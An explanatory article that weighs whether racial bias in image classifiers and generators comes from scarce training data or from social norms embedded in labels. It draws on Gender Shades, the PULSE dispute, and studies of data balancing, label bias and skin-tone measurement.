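# Whether racial bias in vision models comes from under-represented training data or from embedded cultural norms

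## What does it mean to blame the data or the culture?

Computer vision programs sort, compare, describe or produce images. A racially biased program usually either makes more mistakes on some racial groups than on others or attaches certain words, such as "criminal", to some groups more often. Researchers have offered two broad explanations. The first is that the program learned from too few pictures of the affected people. The second is that the captions, the categories and the way photographers took the pictures reflect a society's judgements, so more pictures of the same kind would not help.

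An early and much-cited case fits both explanations. Google launched its Photos app, which tagged users' pictures automatically, in May 2015. At the end of June, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas", as The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015) recounts. Google apologized. Yonatan Zunger, then the company's chief architect of social products, told Alciné that such errors can occur because faces are obscured or because different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing, according to NDTV. NextShark's *Google's Photo Recognition Software Thinks Two Black People are 'Gorillas'* reports that Zunger also named two longer-term repairs: more caution over which labels the app gives to pictures of people, and more reliable detection of faces with dark skin.

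Google's lasting remedy was to stop the app from labelling anything a gorilla, even actual gorillas, as Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported. Grant and Hill (2023) tested the app again for *Where have the gorillas gone?*, eight years after the incident, and it still found no gorillas. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) noted that it also failed to find baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys, and that Apple's photo app found a gorilla only where the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Removing the label prevents the insult but doesn't help outsiders work out what caused it.

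### How an image model learns

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a category. It learns from examples rather than hand-written rules. Engineers collect a large set of example pictures, called a training set, and give each picture a label, which is the category the classifier should return. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the classifier, often many millions of them, so that its answers match the labels as often as possible.

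In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to detect blond hair using CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels for each face. The classifier was correct for about 95% of new faces, but it failed to identify 63% of the blond men as blond, compared with 19% of the blond women. Blond women made up 14% of the training set and blond men less than 1%. These results concern gender, not race, but they show that a classifier can have high overall accuracy and still fail often on a rare group.

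A vision model first turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. Face recognition compares the embeddings of two photographs to judge whether they show the same person. Face analysis estimates an attribute, such as gender or age, from one photograph. General image labelling, which is what Google Photos did, assigns words to anything in the picture. People often confuse these tasks in public debate, but a gap in accuracy between groups on one task need not appear on another. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tests whether errors on two of these tasks are linked.

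### Two explanations for one error

Under-representation means that the training data contains too few images of a group, or too little variety among them, for the model to learn that group as well as others. Training usually counts every mistake equally, so a model can reduce its total error by doing well on the majority and poorly on everyone else. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this danger for imbalanced data. In the Google Photos case, a model trained on few dark-skinned faces might have failed to recognize two people as people, and then assigned them to another category whose pictures were dark.

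An embedded norm is a social judgement or habit that enters the data through labels, captions, categories or ways of photographing people, however many images there are. Likening Black people to apes is an old racist slur. If some of Google's training pictures came from web pages that used the slur, the model could have learned it as an ordinary label. Norms could also have entered through the category list, which let the model label a person as an animal. The offensiveness of the result does not show whether norms or a lack of examples caused it, because the hurt comes from the word's history and would be the same either way.

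The kind of bias also matters. An accuracy gap is a difference between groups in how often the model is wrong. An association bias is a difference in how often the model attaches a label or word to each group. It can exist even when there is no right answer, as when a model labels faces "criminal", since a photograph of a face can't show whether someone is a criminal. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* discusses a case in which Google's image-labelling service returned "gun" for a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand. A Google director responded that "an accurate model may learn or even amplify" biases already in the data. On that view, a model could score well on average and still make the association.

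As a rough guide, scarce data causes accuracy gaps and cultural norms cause biased associations, but each can also cause the other problem. A shortage of images can lead a model to choose a demeaning word, as it may have done with Alciné's photographs. Labels that apply different standards to different groups can raise one group's measured error even when its images are plentiful. Both sources can also affect how a model handles the same picture, so separating them takes purpose-built tests.

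### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence of an accuracy gap comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini began the project in 2016 as a master's thesis at MIT, prompted by her struggles with face-detection software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

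Buolamwini and Gebru began by rating the skin tone of the people in two existing benchmarks, the collections of pictures on which researchers test finished models. A product that fails dark-skinned people can still score well on a benchmark that includes few of them. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a United States government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for guessing gender and age. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A.

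Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries combined a wide range of skin tones with a high share of women in parliament. Three annotators rated each portrait on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type classification that dermatologists use, and a dermatologist supplied the definitive ratings. Types I to III counted as lighter (53.6%) and types IV to VI as darker (46.4%). Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and each includes people with many skin tones. Their findings are about skin tone and gender, so they apply to race only to the extent that skin tone correlates with it.

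"Gender Shades" reports how often products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company, misclassified the portraits in tests run in April and May 2017.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The famous error rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men are the worst results for each group, and they come from two different products, IBM's and Face++'s. The widest gap within one product was IBM's, at 34.4 percentage points.

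Picture quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the African portraits varied more in pose and resolution than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru separately analyzed the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting and covered the widest range of skin types. Error rates for darker-skinned women in this group still ranged from 23.8% to 36.0%, while no product exceeded 1.6% for lighter-skinned women or men. The comparison includes only 91 lighter-skinned people.

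Dark skin alone does not explain the table either. Face++ did marginally better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, but failed on more than a third of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with facial geometries or "gender display norms" that were rarer in the training data. Their suggestion combines both explanations. For example, a model might have been trained on too few images of women with a certain hairstyle, and have learned to recognize women by the customs of another place.

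*Gender Shades* could only suggest that training data was to blame, because the vendors' documentation did not say what data they had used. It measured the outputs of three closed products and the make-up of two public benchmarks, neither of which shows what the products were trained on. Later writers have sometimes assumed the answer. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes the audited products' training sets as overwhelmingly lighter-skinned, but *Gender Shades* found this only of the benchmarks. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) is more careful, noting that the audit did not investigate causes.

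The gap also appears beyond the original three products. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* reports a similar disparity on the parliamentary portraits for an open-source classifier trained for that study. On a second collection, MORPH, which records race instead of skin type, that classifier and products from Amazon and Microsoft all did worst on African-American women.

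### The PULSE dispute

The argument over causes became a public quarrel in June 2020, prompted by a program that sharpens faces. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to turn a tiny, blurred portrait into a sharp one. The method searches the output of StyleGAN, a model that generates imaginary faces, for a face that matches the blurred picture when reduced to the same size. It does not recover the original face, because many sharp faces shrink to the same blur. StyleGAN was trained on portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

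On 20 June a Twitter user fed the program a pixelated picture of Barack Obama and got back a white man's face. VentureBeat described similar results, including a white Muhammad Ali. Brad Wyble of Penn State University called the Obama picture a warning about bias in AI. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" (Synced, 2020). He argued that the Flickr collection contained mainly white people, and that the same system, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African.

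Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, objected to the framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote in a post preserved in an AI Incident Database report. She directed LeCun to a tutorial she had given with a colleague and to the work of scholars from marginalized communities, who in her view had explained the point many times without being listened to.

Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, recorded the rest of the exchange in an article for The Gradient. LeCun answered that he had never claimed data was the only cause, and that his remark concerned this one program. He listed five sources of societal bias: the data, the features a designer chooses, the model's architecture, its training objective, and the way people deploy it. But he still held that data was the main source in modern systems, because they learn their features from raw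 images. He said the most efficient remedy was to equalize how often each category appears in training. Critics replied that equalizing is itself a decision about the algorithm. Others focused on developers' conduct rather than the mathematics. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, told The Verge that failing to test for people of colour was astounding negligence, and connected it to who gets to build such systems.

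The evidence mostly favours LeCun on the narrow question of why Obama's face came out white. Menon and colleagues added a section to their paper testing several explanations. Changing which region of StyleGAN's output the program searched made no difference, nor did restarting the search from many random points. The program found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people and 83.4% of white people in a balanced test collection, a difference they judged too small to be the primary cause. That left StyleGAN itself, and they cited an outside count in which 72.6% of its generated faces were white and 10.1% were Black. But they acknowledged that generators of this type may exaggerate an imbalance in their training data, so these proportions may not match those in the training photographs.

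Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, later ran an experiment similar to LeCun's Senegal one, with cats and dogs in place of people. The majority animal in the training data determined which way PULSE usually erred. When the training set was 80% dogs, PULSE turned 80% of cats into dogs and 2% of dogs into cats. When it was 80% cats, PULSE turned 98% of dogs into cats and 1% of cats into dogs.

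The algorithm, however, had made the error much larger. Suppose that four animals in five are dogs, and that a blurred picture is at most twice as likely to arise from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the picture shows a dog is at least

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

A program that always picks the likelier answer will therefore produce a dog every time, and the one-fifth minority of cats disappears from the output. Jalal and colleagues compared this with a method that draws its answer at random, in proportion to the probabilities. With the same training data, the random method turned about as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats. But where cats are a quarter as common as dogs, this means each cat is four times as likely to be changed. To equalize the rates, Jalal and colleagues had to weight the two groups equally, which changes the data's proportions. Gebru's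 wider point still holds, since a different program would have done less damage with the same pictures.

Some of the disagreement also came from the word "data". LeCun's sentence is true under either explanation, because data includes captions and categories as well as head counts. His proposed remedy, equal frequencies, addresses only the head counts. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, similarly object to the phrase "data is biased" because it treats a data set as a fixed object and leaves out the human choices and norms that produced it. They add that some problems arise later, when engineers define the model or design its interface.

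### Model design and the camera

In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker, then at Google Research, argues that a model's design can contribute to bias along with its training data. Repairing the data, she argues, requires engineers to know in advance which characteristics will cause trouble and to have complete labels for those characteristics and their proxies. Both are expensive and often infeasible. If design choices also affect the harm, engineers can reduce it without first labeling everyone in the training set. Hooker discusses choices such as how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can influence the result. Either choice can change accuracy for groups that are under-represented in the data.

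In earlier work on blond hair, Hooker and colleagues kept the celebrity portraits the same but removed 95% of the model's internal connections, a common way to shrink a model until it fits on a phone. Overall accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.4%. The rate at which the model wrongly called men blond rose by half, from a low base of 0.93%, while the same rate for women rose by 6%. Counting all errors, however, the increase was about a quarter for both men and women. The gap was wider between age groups among men, with errors growing by 49% for older men and 8% for young ones. Since the data hadn't changed, the compression caused these increases. But the pictures whose answers changed were disproportionately of people with attributes that were rare in the training set. Compression seems to have made the effects of under-representation worse, so model design adds to that explanation of bias more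 than it competes with it. The experiment covered only gender and age, and whether the same holds for race is an inference.

Cameras are another possible source of bias, and they involve both data and culture. Buolamwini and Gebru note that manufacturers have often tuned default settings to expose lighter skin well. Darker faces may then be underexposed and lose detail that a classifier needs. This social habit can therefore produce an ordinary accuracy gap, and adding more equally dark photographs would not restore the missing detail. The habit can also cause a shortage of training images. Most large face collections are built by running a face detector over a mass of pictures, so any group whose faces the detector tends to miss will be scarcer in the collection.

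## How could the two sources be told apart in principle?

A group can be rare in a dataset without appearing with any particular label more often than other groups do, or common and still appear with a demeaning label too often. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines these two problems separately, which makes it possible to work out what a given repair would change.

### Shares and associations

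Representation bias is the distance between a group's share of the data and a target share that somebody has chosen. With several groups, the measure takes the largest distance:

representation bias = largest |target share − actual share| over all groups

Suppose the target is half men and half women, but men appear in 80% of the images. The representation bias is |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.3. This is a first-order statistic because it depends only on how common each group is.

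Association bias compares how often a label occurs inside a group and outside it:

association bias = largest |P(label | in the group) − P(label | outside the group)| over all groups and labels

If captions mention crime in 6% of pictures of one group and 2% of pictures of everyone else, the association bias for that label is 0.04. This is a second-order statistic because it depends on how the group and the label vary together.

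The two measures can change independently. If a collection has 1,000 pictures of a group and 9,000 of other people, adding 8,000 pictures of the group from the same sources brings the group to half of the collection. Its representation bias, measured against a target of equal shares, falls from 0.4 to zero. But if captions still mention crime at the same rates as before, the association bias remains 0.04.

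Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also define both measures for models. A model's representation bias is the distance between the target and the average probability it gives a group. They measured this by asking CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, to choose between "man" and "woman" for everyday pictures. A model's association bias is the difference between groups in its average score for a label. Comparing each measure in a dataset and in the model trained on it shows whether training reduced or amplified the skew. Balancing the data late in training reduced representation bias more easily than association bias, though the experiments concerned perceived gender, not race.

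Neither measure uses a correct answer, so explaining why a model is wrong more often about one group requires a separate analysis.

### Three parts of an accuracy gap

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's average error into noise, bias and variance. Engineers could train the same classifier many times, each time on a fresh random sample of pictures, and show every trained version the same face.

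Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible guess from a picture, for example because underexposure has removed detail. Bias, in the statistical sense and not the sense of prejudice, is the error of the majority answer across versions of the classifier, compared with the best possible guess. It tends to be large when the classifier is too simple to fit a group's pictures. Variance is the error that comes from individual versions differing from the majority answer. Small training samples increase it because each version then depends heavily on which few pictures it was trained on. Where the majority answer is wrong, differing from it can help, so Chen and colleagues count variance there as negative.

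The gap between two groups is then

gap = |(noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)|

Equal error rates don't prove that two groups have equally good data, because differences in the data can cancel out. Group B might have worse-lit photographs than Group A but many more of them, and end up with the same error rate.

More pictures reduce variance, and a more flexible classifier reduces bias. Engineers can reduce noise only by recording something new, such as a better-lit photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, any classifier that closes the gap using the same inputs must perform worse than the best possible classifier.

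The under-representation explanation is mainly about variance, the error that comes from training on a limited sample. But a group's size is a poor guide to its total error. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, white patients made up 70.8% of the data and Hispanic patients 3.4%, yet the error was lowest for Hispanic patients. This was one of three case studies, none of which used images.

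### Reading a learning curve

To estimate how much of a gap comes from sample size, Chen and colleagues train a classifier on larger and larger subsets of the data and plot each group's error. The curve usually follows the formula

error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples from the group. The constant α sets how much error more examples can remove, and β sets how quickly they remove it. The constant δ is the error floor, which remains no matter how many examples of the same kind engineers add.

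Suppose α is 2 and β is 0.5 for two groups, so the removable error is 2/√n. Group A has 40,000 images and an error floor of 2%, and Group B has 2,500 images and an error floor of 5%.

| Training images | Removable error | Error floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 40,000 | 2/√40,000 = 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Group B, 2,500 | 2/√2,500 = 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Group B, 40,000 | 2/√40,000 = 1% | 5% | 6% |

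Raising Group B to 40,000 images cuts the gap from six percentage points to three, so half of the gap came from sample size. More images would help little, since Group B's error would be 5.2% even with a million.

Chen and colleagues found both sorts of outcome in real data. When they predicted income from census records, their model missed high earners at different rates for men and women. That gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but their fitted curves implied that about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. When they predicted ratings from book reviews, they estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap completely.

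An error floor can come from bad lighting, a classifier that is too simple, disagreement among annotators, or narrow data. If all 40,000 pictures of Group B were passport photographs, adding another 40,000 would do little to help the model recognize the same people at a party. Group B would still be under-represented, in variety rather than number, so attributing the whole floor to cultural norms would be a mistake. Chen and colleagues also do not analyze historical bias in the labels.

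Even the height of the floor is usually uncertain. At the sample sizes engineers can afford, the removable part tends to dominate the curve, and many different floors fit the same points. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, ran into this problem with an extended formula. They added a term for the total amount of data, because examples from one group can also help a classifier with another:

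error for a group = σ²n_g^(−p) + τ²n^(−q) + δ

n_g is the number of examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups combined. If τ is close to zero, only the group's own examples help. If σ is close to zero, examples from any group help about equally, so the group's share of the data hardly matters. In photographs of skin lesions, the fit suggested that other patients' images helped the classifier with people under 55 but barely helped with older people. For book reviews, the fitted floor was 0.41 stars for history books and nearly zero for fantasy, but the fantasy estimate had a standard deviation of 0.72. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading such estimates literally.

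Their formula also implies that, if the groups have the same constants, a minority should generally supply more than its population share of the training data to minimize total error across the population. With p at 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the examples. A dataset that mirrors the population can therefore still under-represent the minority for training.

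### When a group's share makes no difference

A more direct test is to change a group's share of the training data, retrain the model and see whether its error changes. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* with chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They kept the total number of examples fixed and raised one group's share from zero to 100% in ten-point steps. The results varied widely. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether their images made up none or all of the data in its final training stage. The skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when its training included none from that source.

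Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for these differences: that a group was scarce in the earlier training data, that the original model did badly on it, or that one label was much more common than the other. None consistently predicted which groups would benefit. The distance between groups in the model's embeddings was a better predictor. If two groups' pictures with the same label have similar embeddings, the model learns about one group from examples of the other.

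They also proved a limit for models in which only the last layer changes. Let ε be the largest difference between the groups in the probability of falling in any region of the embedding space, once the label is fixed. Then, for any two mixes of training data,

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix cannot move a group's accuracy by more than two percentage points.

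In a small experiment, Alloula and colleagues trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, with some digits coloured red and others green. The model still performed well when one colour was missing from its later training data, because colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is odd. But when they left out the digits below five, accuracy on those digits dropped sharply. With two large chest X-ray models, balancing the data by race or gender had little effect, while balancing it by imaging procedure or camera view raised average group accuracy by about three percentage points. They caution that comparing white patients with all others may hide differences among the other groups.

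*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports tests that removed up to 100% of a disadvantaged group from the training data but kept its members in the test data. Based on these tests, it argues that fairness research overemphasizes under-representation and that other faults in the data can matter more. If changing a group's share of the training data leaves a particular gap unchanged, that counts against scarcity as the cause. But it is weak evidence for cultural norms, because poor lighting or an unsuitable model could leave the same gap.

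### When the labels are skewed

Learning curves show how well a model's answers match the recorded labels. If annotators applied different standards to different groups, the training and test labels may share the same bias.

Suppose annotators mark "untidy hair" on 10% of the pictures of Group A and 20% of the pictures of Group B, but they would mark 10% in both groups under an agreed rule. They mark all the hair that is untidy under the rule, but also some neat hairstyles in Group B. A model trained on these marks reproduces 95% of them in each group, with as many false alarms as misses.

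| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Untidy under the agreed rule | 10% | 10% |
| Marked untidy by annotators | 10% | 20% |
| Flagged untidy by the model | 10% | 20% |
| Model's agreement with annotators | 95% | 95% |
| Model's agreement with the rule | 95% | 87.5% |

The last figure assumes that the model's misses in Group B are spread evenly across the correctly and wrongly marked pictures. An auditor with only the annotators' marks would find no accuracy gap, even though the model flags Group B twice as often, an association bias of 0.10.

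More pictures marked by the same annotators would widen the real accuracy gap. With unlimited data, a good model would copy the annotators perfectly, so it would agree with the rule on every picture of Group A and on 90% of the pictures of Group B. The real gap would grow from 7.5 to 10 percentage points, while the measured gap would stay at zero.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, observed a similar pattern in experiments. They define label bias as a difference between groups in how often the recorded label matches the thing that engineers really want to predict:

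P(recorded label = intended label | Group A) ≠ P(recorded label = intended label | Group B)

In the hair example, the two probabilities are 100% and 90%. Li and colleagues point out that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because doing so requires knowing what the label should have been.

One of their experiments used 1,471 Twitter posts, each of which about ten workers had checked for offensive language. To create a worst case, they kept only the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between African American English and other posts. As they added training examples, the accuracy gap measured with these labels shrank towards zero, but the gap measured with more carefully collected labels widened. Judged by the skewed labels, the wrong group appeared to be disadvantaged. Because the experiment used text and deliberately extreme labels, it shows that the problem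 can happen, but not how common it is in image data.

Labels can be biased even when annotators aren't prejudiced. Li and colleagues cite pulse oximeters, the clip-on devices that estimate blood oxygen, which missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained on those readings would learn the devices' errors too.

### Balancing compared with relabelling

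Giving Groups A and B equal numbers of pictures does nothing for the hair labels, because the marks still cover 10% of one group and 20% of the other. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, distinguish this from joint balancing, which adjusts the combinations of group and label. Each example receives the weight

P(label) × P(group) / P(label and group)

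If the two groups are equally large, 15% of all pictures are marked "untidy". A marked picture then counts 1.5 times in Group A and 0.75 times in Group B. After this weighting, marked pictures make up 15% of each group, and the association disappears from the training data.

However, the weighting leaves the wrong labels in place. If the model can distinguish the groups and the annotators were consistent, the best-fitting answer for each picture stays the same, so the model will still flag 20% of Group B in an ordinary selection of pictures. If the annotators were inconsistent, the weighting can change some borderline answers, but it still doesn't restore the agreed rule. Relabelling the pictures under that rule does restore it, because it changes the answers the model learns from.

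Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain why it matters whether the model can tell the groups apart. The probability of a label is a weighted average of the standards for each group:

P(label | picture) = sum over groups of P(label | picture, group) × P(group | picture)

Suppose a hairstyle is equally common in both groups, but annotators always flag it in Group B and never in Group A. If the picture reveals the person's group, the model can learn a separate standard for each. If it doesn't, the model has to apply one blended standard. With equally large groups, the probability that a picture with the hairstyle is flagged is 50%. If Group B supplies only a tenth of the pictures, the probability is 10%, and the model will normally leave the hairstyle unflagged. Adding more pictures of Group B labelled the same way would then extend the harsher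 standard to both groups. Jones and Glocker's experiments with deliberately mislabelled medical images fit this account.

### Why the same data can fit opposite explanations

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) argue in *No Fair Lunch* that, in general, even a careful analysis of the pictures and labels couldn't settle the cause without any of these changes. They consider what a perfect classifier would learn from a skewed medical dataset, which sets aside errors that come from having too few examples. They call a dataset unbiased if features that reveal the patient's group don't help predict the label once the features caused by the disease are known. They describe three ways a dataset can fail to meet this condition.

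In a presentation disparity, the same condition looks different in different groups. Breast cancer can look different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. Clinics in one region may also scan patients at a later stage of a disease than clinics elsewhere.

In a prevalence disparity, a condition appears more often in one group's images than in another's. The difference may be real, as with Alzheimer's disease, which is more common in older people. But unequal access to dermatologists can also change which patients from each racial group appear in a collection, making a skin disease look more or less common in a group than it is.

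An annotation disparity occurs when people or software record the same condition differently for different groups. Jones and colleagues give the example of a program that derives labels from radiology reports and processes English better than Spanish.

Of the three disparities, annotation disparity is the closest match to a cultural norm embedded in a classifier's labels, but norms can also cause the other two. Camera settings that favour lighter skin would create a presentation disparity, and a habit of photographing one group mainly at crime scenes would create a prevalence disparity.

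Some of these differences belong in a model's predictions. To decide which, Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether a difference would still exist in an imagined, unbiased setting where the model would be used. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would remain, but the effect of unequal access to a clinic would not.

The hair example shows why data alone can't make this choice. Suppose nobody has written down a rule for "untidy", and the collection contains only pictures, group labels and annotators' marks. One explanation is that 20% of Group B have untidy hair and the annotators recorded it correctly. Another is that 10% do, and the annotators marked all of them plus one in nine of the others:

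0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.20

Both explanations fit the same labels on the same images, and a model would learn the same thing in either case, but the right fix differs. Forcing equal rates would make the model wrong about Group B if the first explanation is true, while leaving the rates alone would repeat the annotators' double standard if the second is true. Jones and colleagues argue that anyone can construct such opposing causal models for any dataset, so every method of measuring or reducing bias relies on assumptions about how the data arose.

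Telling the two sources apart requires either an intervention, such as changing the labels and retraining, or knowledge from outside the dataset. In medicine, a biopsy can sometimes supply that knowledge. For a word like "untidy", the outside standard is a decision about how people should use the word, and that decision is itself a social norm.

Interventions can also be ambiguous, because when balancing the training data fails, the cause could be a cultural norm or a feature that nobody thought to balance. Schrouff and colleagues trained models to sort digits into high and low when the colour of added noise usually indicated the answer. Balancing digit and colour jointly raised accuracy on the worst-affected combination of the two from 38% to 84%. That accuracy reached only 56% when they added a second misleading mark that the balancing ignored, and it was practically zero when the noise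 colour depended on both the digit and a hidden factor. In celebrity portraits, jointly balancing blond hair and perceived gender raised accuracy on the worst group from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. Schrouff and colleagues suspected that another characteristic, which they had not balanced, explained the gap.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that comparisons between groups may be invalid when the test data are unrepresentative, unless researchers state how the data were selected. For example, if the test set contains only difficult pictures of one group, that group's higher error rate may reflect the selection.

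### Four tests

Changing group shares and relabelling alter the training data, whereas a counterfactual image test keeps the model fixed and alters one attribute of a picture, such as skin tone. If the model answers differently, it is responding to that attribute or to something else the editing changed. The test can't show how the model acquired the response. A model might fail on an artificially darkened face because it saw few dark faces in training, or because the training captions labelled such faces differently. More mistakes on a question with a checkable answer fit scarcity better, while an answer that adds an insult or names a different occupation fits an embedded norm better.

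Tracing works backwards, from a model to its training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender and race of people in a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. A straight-line fit based on simple counts of how often gender and words appeared together predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two models trained on the collection, CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. This is strong evidence of a link, but it is a correlation, and the figure is for gender, not race.

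A similar calculation for race would use less reliable labels. Two people who judged the race of individuals in 648 images had an agreement score of 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Errors in such labels can make a real association look weaker or, if they are more common for some groups, create a false one.

| Test | Prediction if under-representation is the cause | Prediction if an embedded norm is the cause | What could mislead |
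|---|---|---|---|
| Changing group shares | The group's error falls as its share rises. | The association stays much the same if new images carry the old labels. | New images may lack variety. A flat result may also come from poor lighting or an unsuitable model. |
| Relabelling under one rule | The accuracy gap changes little. | Differences in how often the model attaches the label move towards those under the rule. | People may disagree about the rule. Old test labels can make a better model look worse. |
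| Altering one attribute of an image | Errors become more common when a face takes on the rarer attribute. | The model attaches different words even when nothing relevant has changed. | Editing may change other features. The result doesn't reveal how the model learned its response. |
| Tracing associations to the data | Errors are highest for people and settings with few training images. | The model's associations follow the pairings of groups and words in the data. | A third factor may explain the correlation. Labels of perceived race are uncertain. |

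## How are race and skin tone measured in photographs?

To compare errors between groups, researchers first have to decide who belongs to each group, and photographs rarely come with that information. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, searched the captions of a standard collection of 123,287 images for the word "skin" and found only 12 images with a caption describing someone's skin tone. Researchers therefore ask the people pictured how they identify, ask observers to assign a race, or measure the colour of the skin.

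The choice of measure can change which cause appears to explain a model's errors. Suppose a model fails on some people because the camera underexposed dark skin. A researcher who measures skin tone well would see errors rise as skin gets darker. But if the researcher measures tone poorly and records race accurately, errors may correlate more strongly with race than with measured tone. The researcher may then look for a cultural explanation for a problem caused by underexposure.

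### The Fitzpatrick scale

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* used the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disorders. The scale originally had four types, all meant for white skin, and Fitzpatrick later added types V and VI for brown and black skin. The types describe how skin reacts to the sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. Doctors find a patient's type by asking about these reactions or by examining the patient. A photograph doesn't show how skin reacts to the sun, so people who rate photographs on the scale are judging skin colour instead.

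*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) tested how well Fitzpatrick types match skin colour. Its 345 volunteers, 181 of whom identified as Black or African-American and 164 as white, visited a test facility in Maryland affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security. Staff held a colormeter against each volunteer's cheekbones. The device lights a small patch of skin with its own lamps and records the colour. The volunteers also picked the sentence that best described how their skin reacts to the sun, which gave their Fitzpatrick type.

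Fitzpatrick type accounted for 48% of the variation in measured skin lightness. Race, recorded in just two categories, accounted for 72%, and the two together accounted for 77%. Most of the link between type and lightness arose because Black volunteers most often chose type VI and white volunteers most often chose type III. Within each racial group, the rank correlation was only 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match. A study that sorts people by self-reported Fitzpatrick type may therefore be sorting them largely by race.

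Observers assigned the skin-type ratings in *Gender Shades* by looking at portraits, and Howard and colleagues don't accept these ratings as Fitzpatrick types. The audit's broad division into lighter and darker skin probably survives this criticism, since many of its portraits came from countries at opposite ends of the skin-tone range. Comparisons between neighbouring types would be harder to defend.

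### Reading colour from pixels

Software can also calculate skin tone from the picture itself. The usual starting point is CIELAB, a colour system designed to match human vision. It describes each colour with three numbers: L\* for lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a\* for the balance of red and green, and b\* for the balance of yellow and blue. The individual typology angle combines lightness and yellowness:

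angle = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

For a cheek with L\* of 65 and b\* of 15, the fraction is 15/15 = 1 and the angle is 45°. A common rule treats angles above 28° as light skin, corresponding to Fitzpatrick types I to III. If the same person steps into the shade and L\* falls to 55, with b\* unchanged, the angle drops to 18° and the rule classes the skin as dark.

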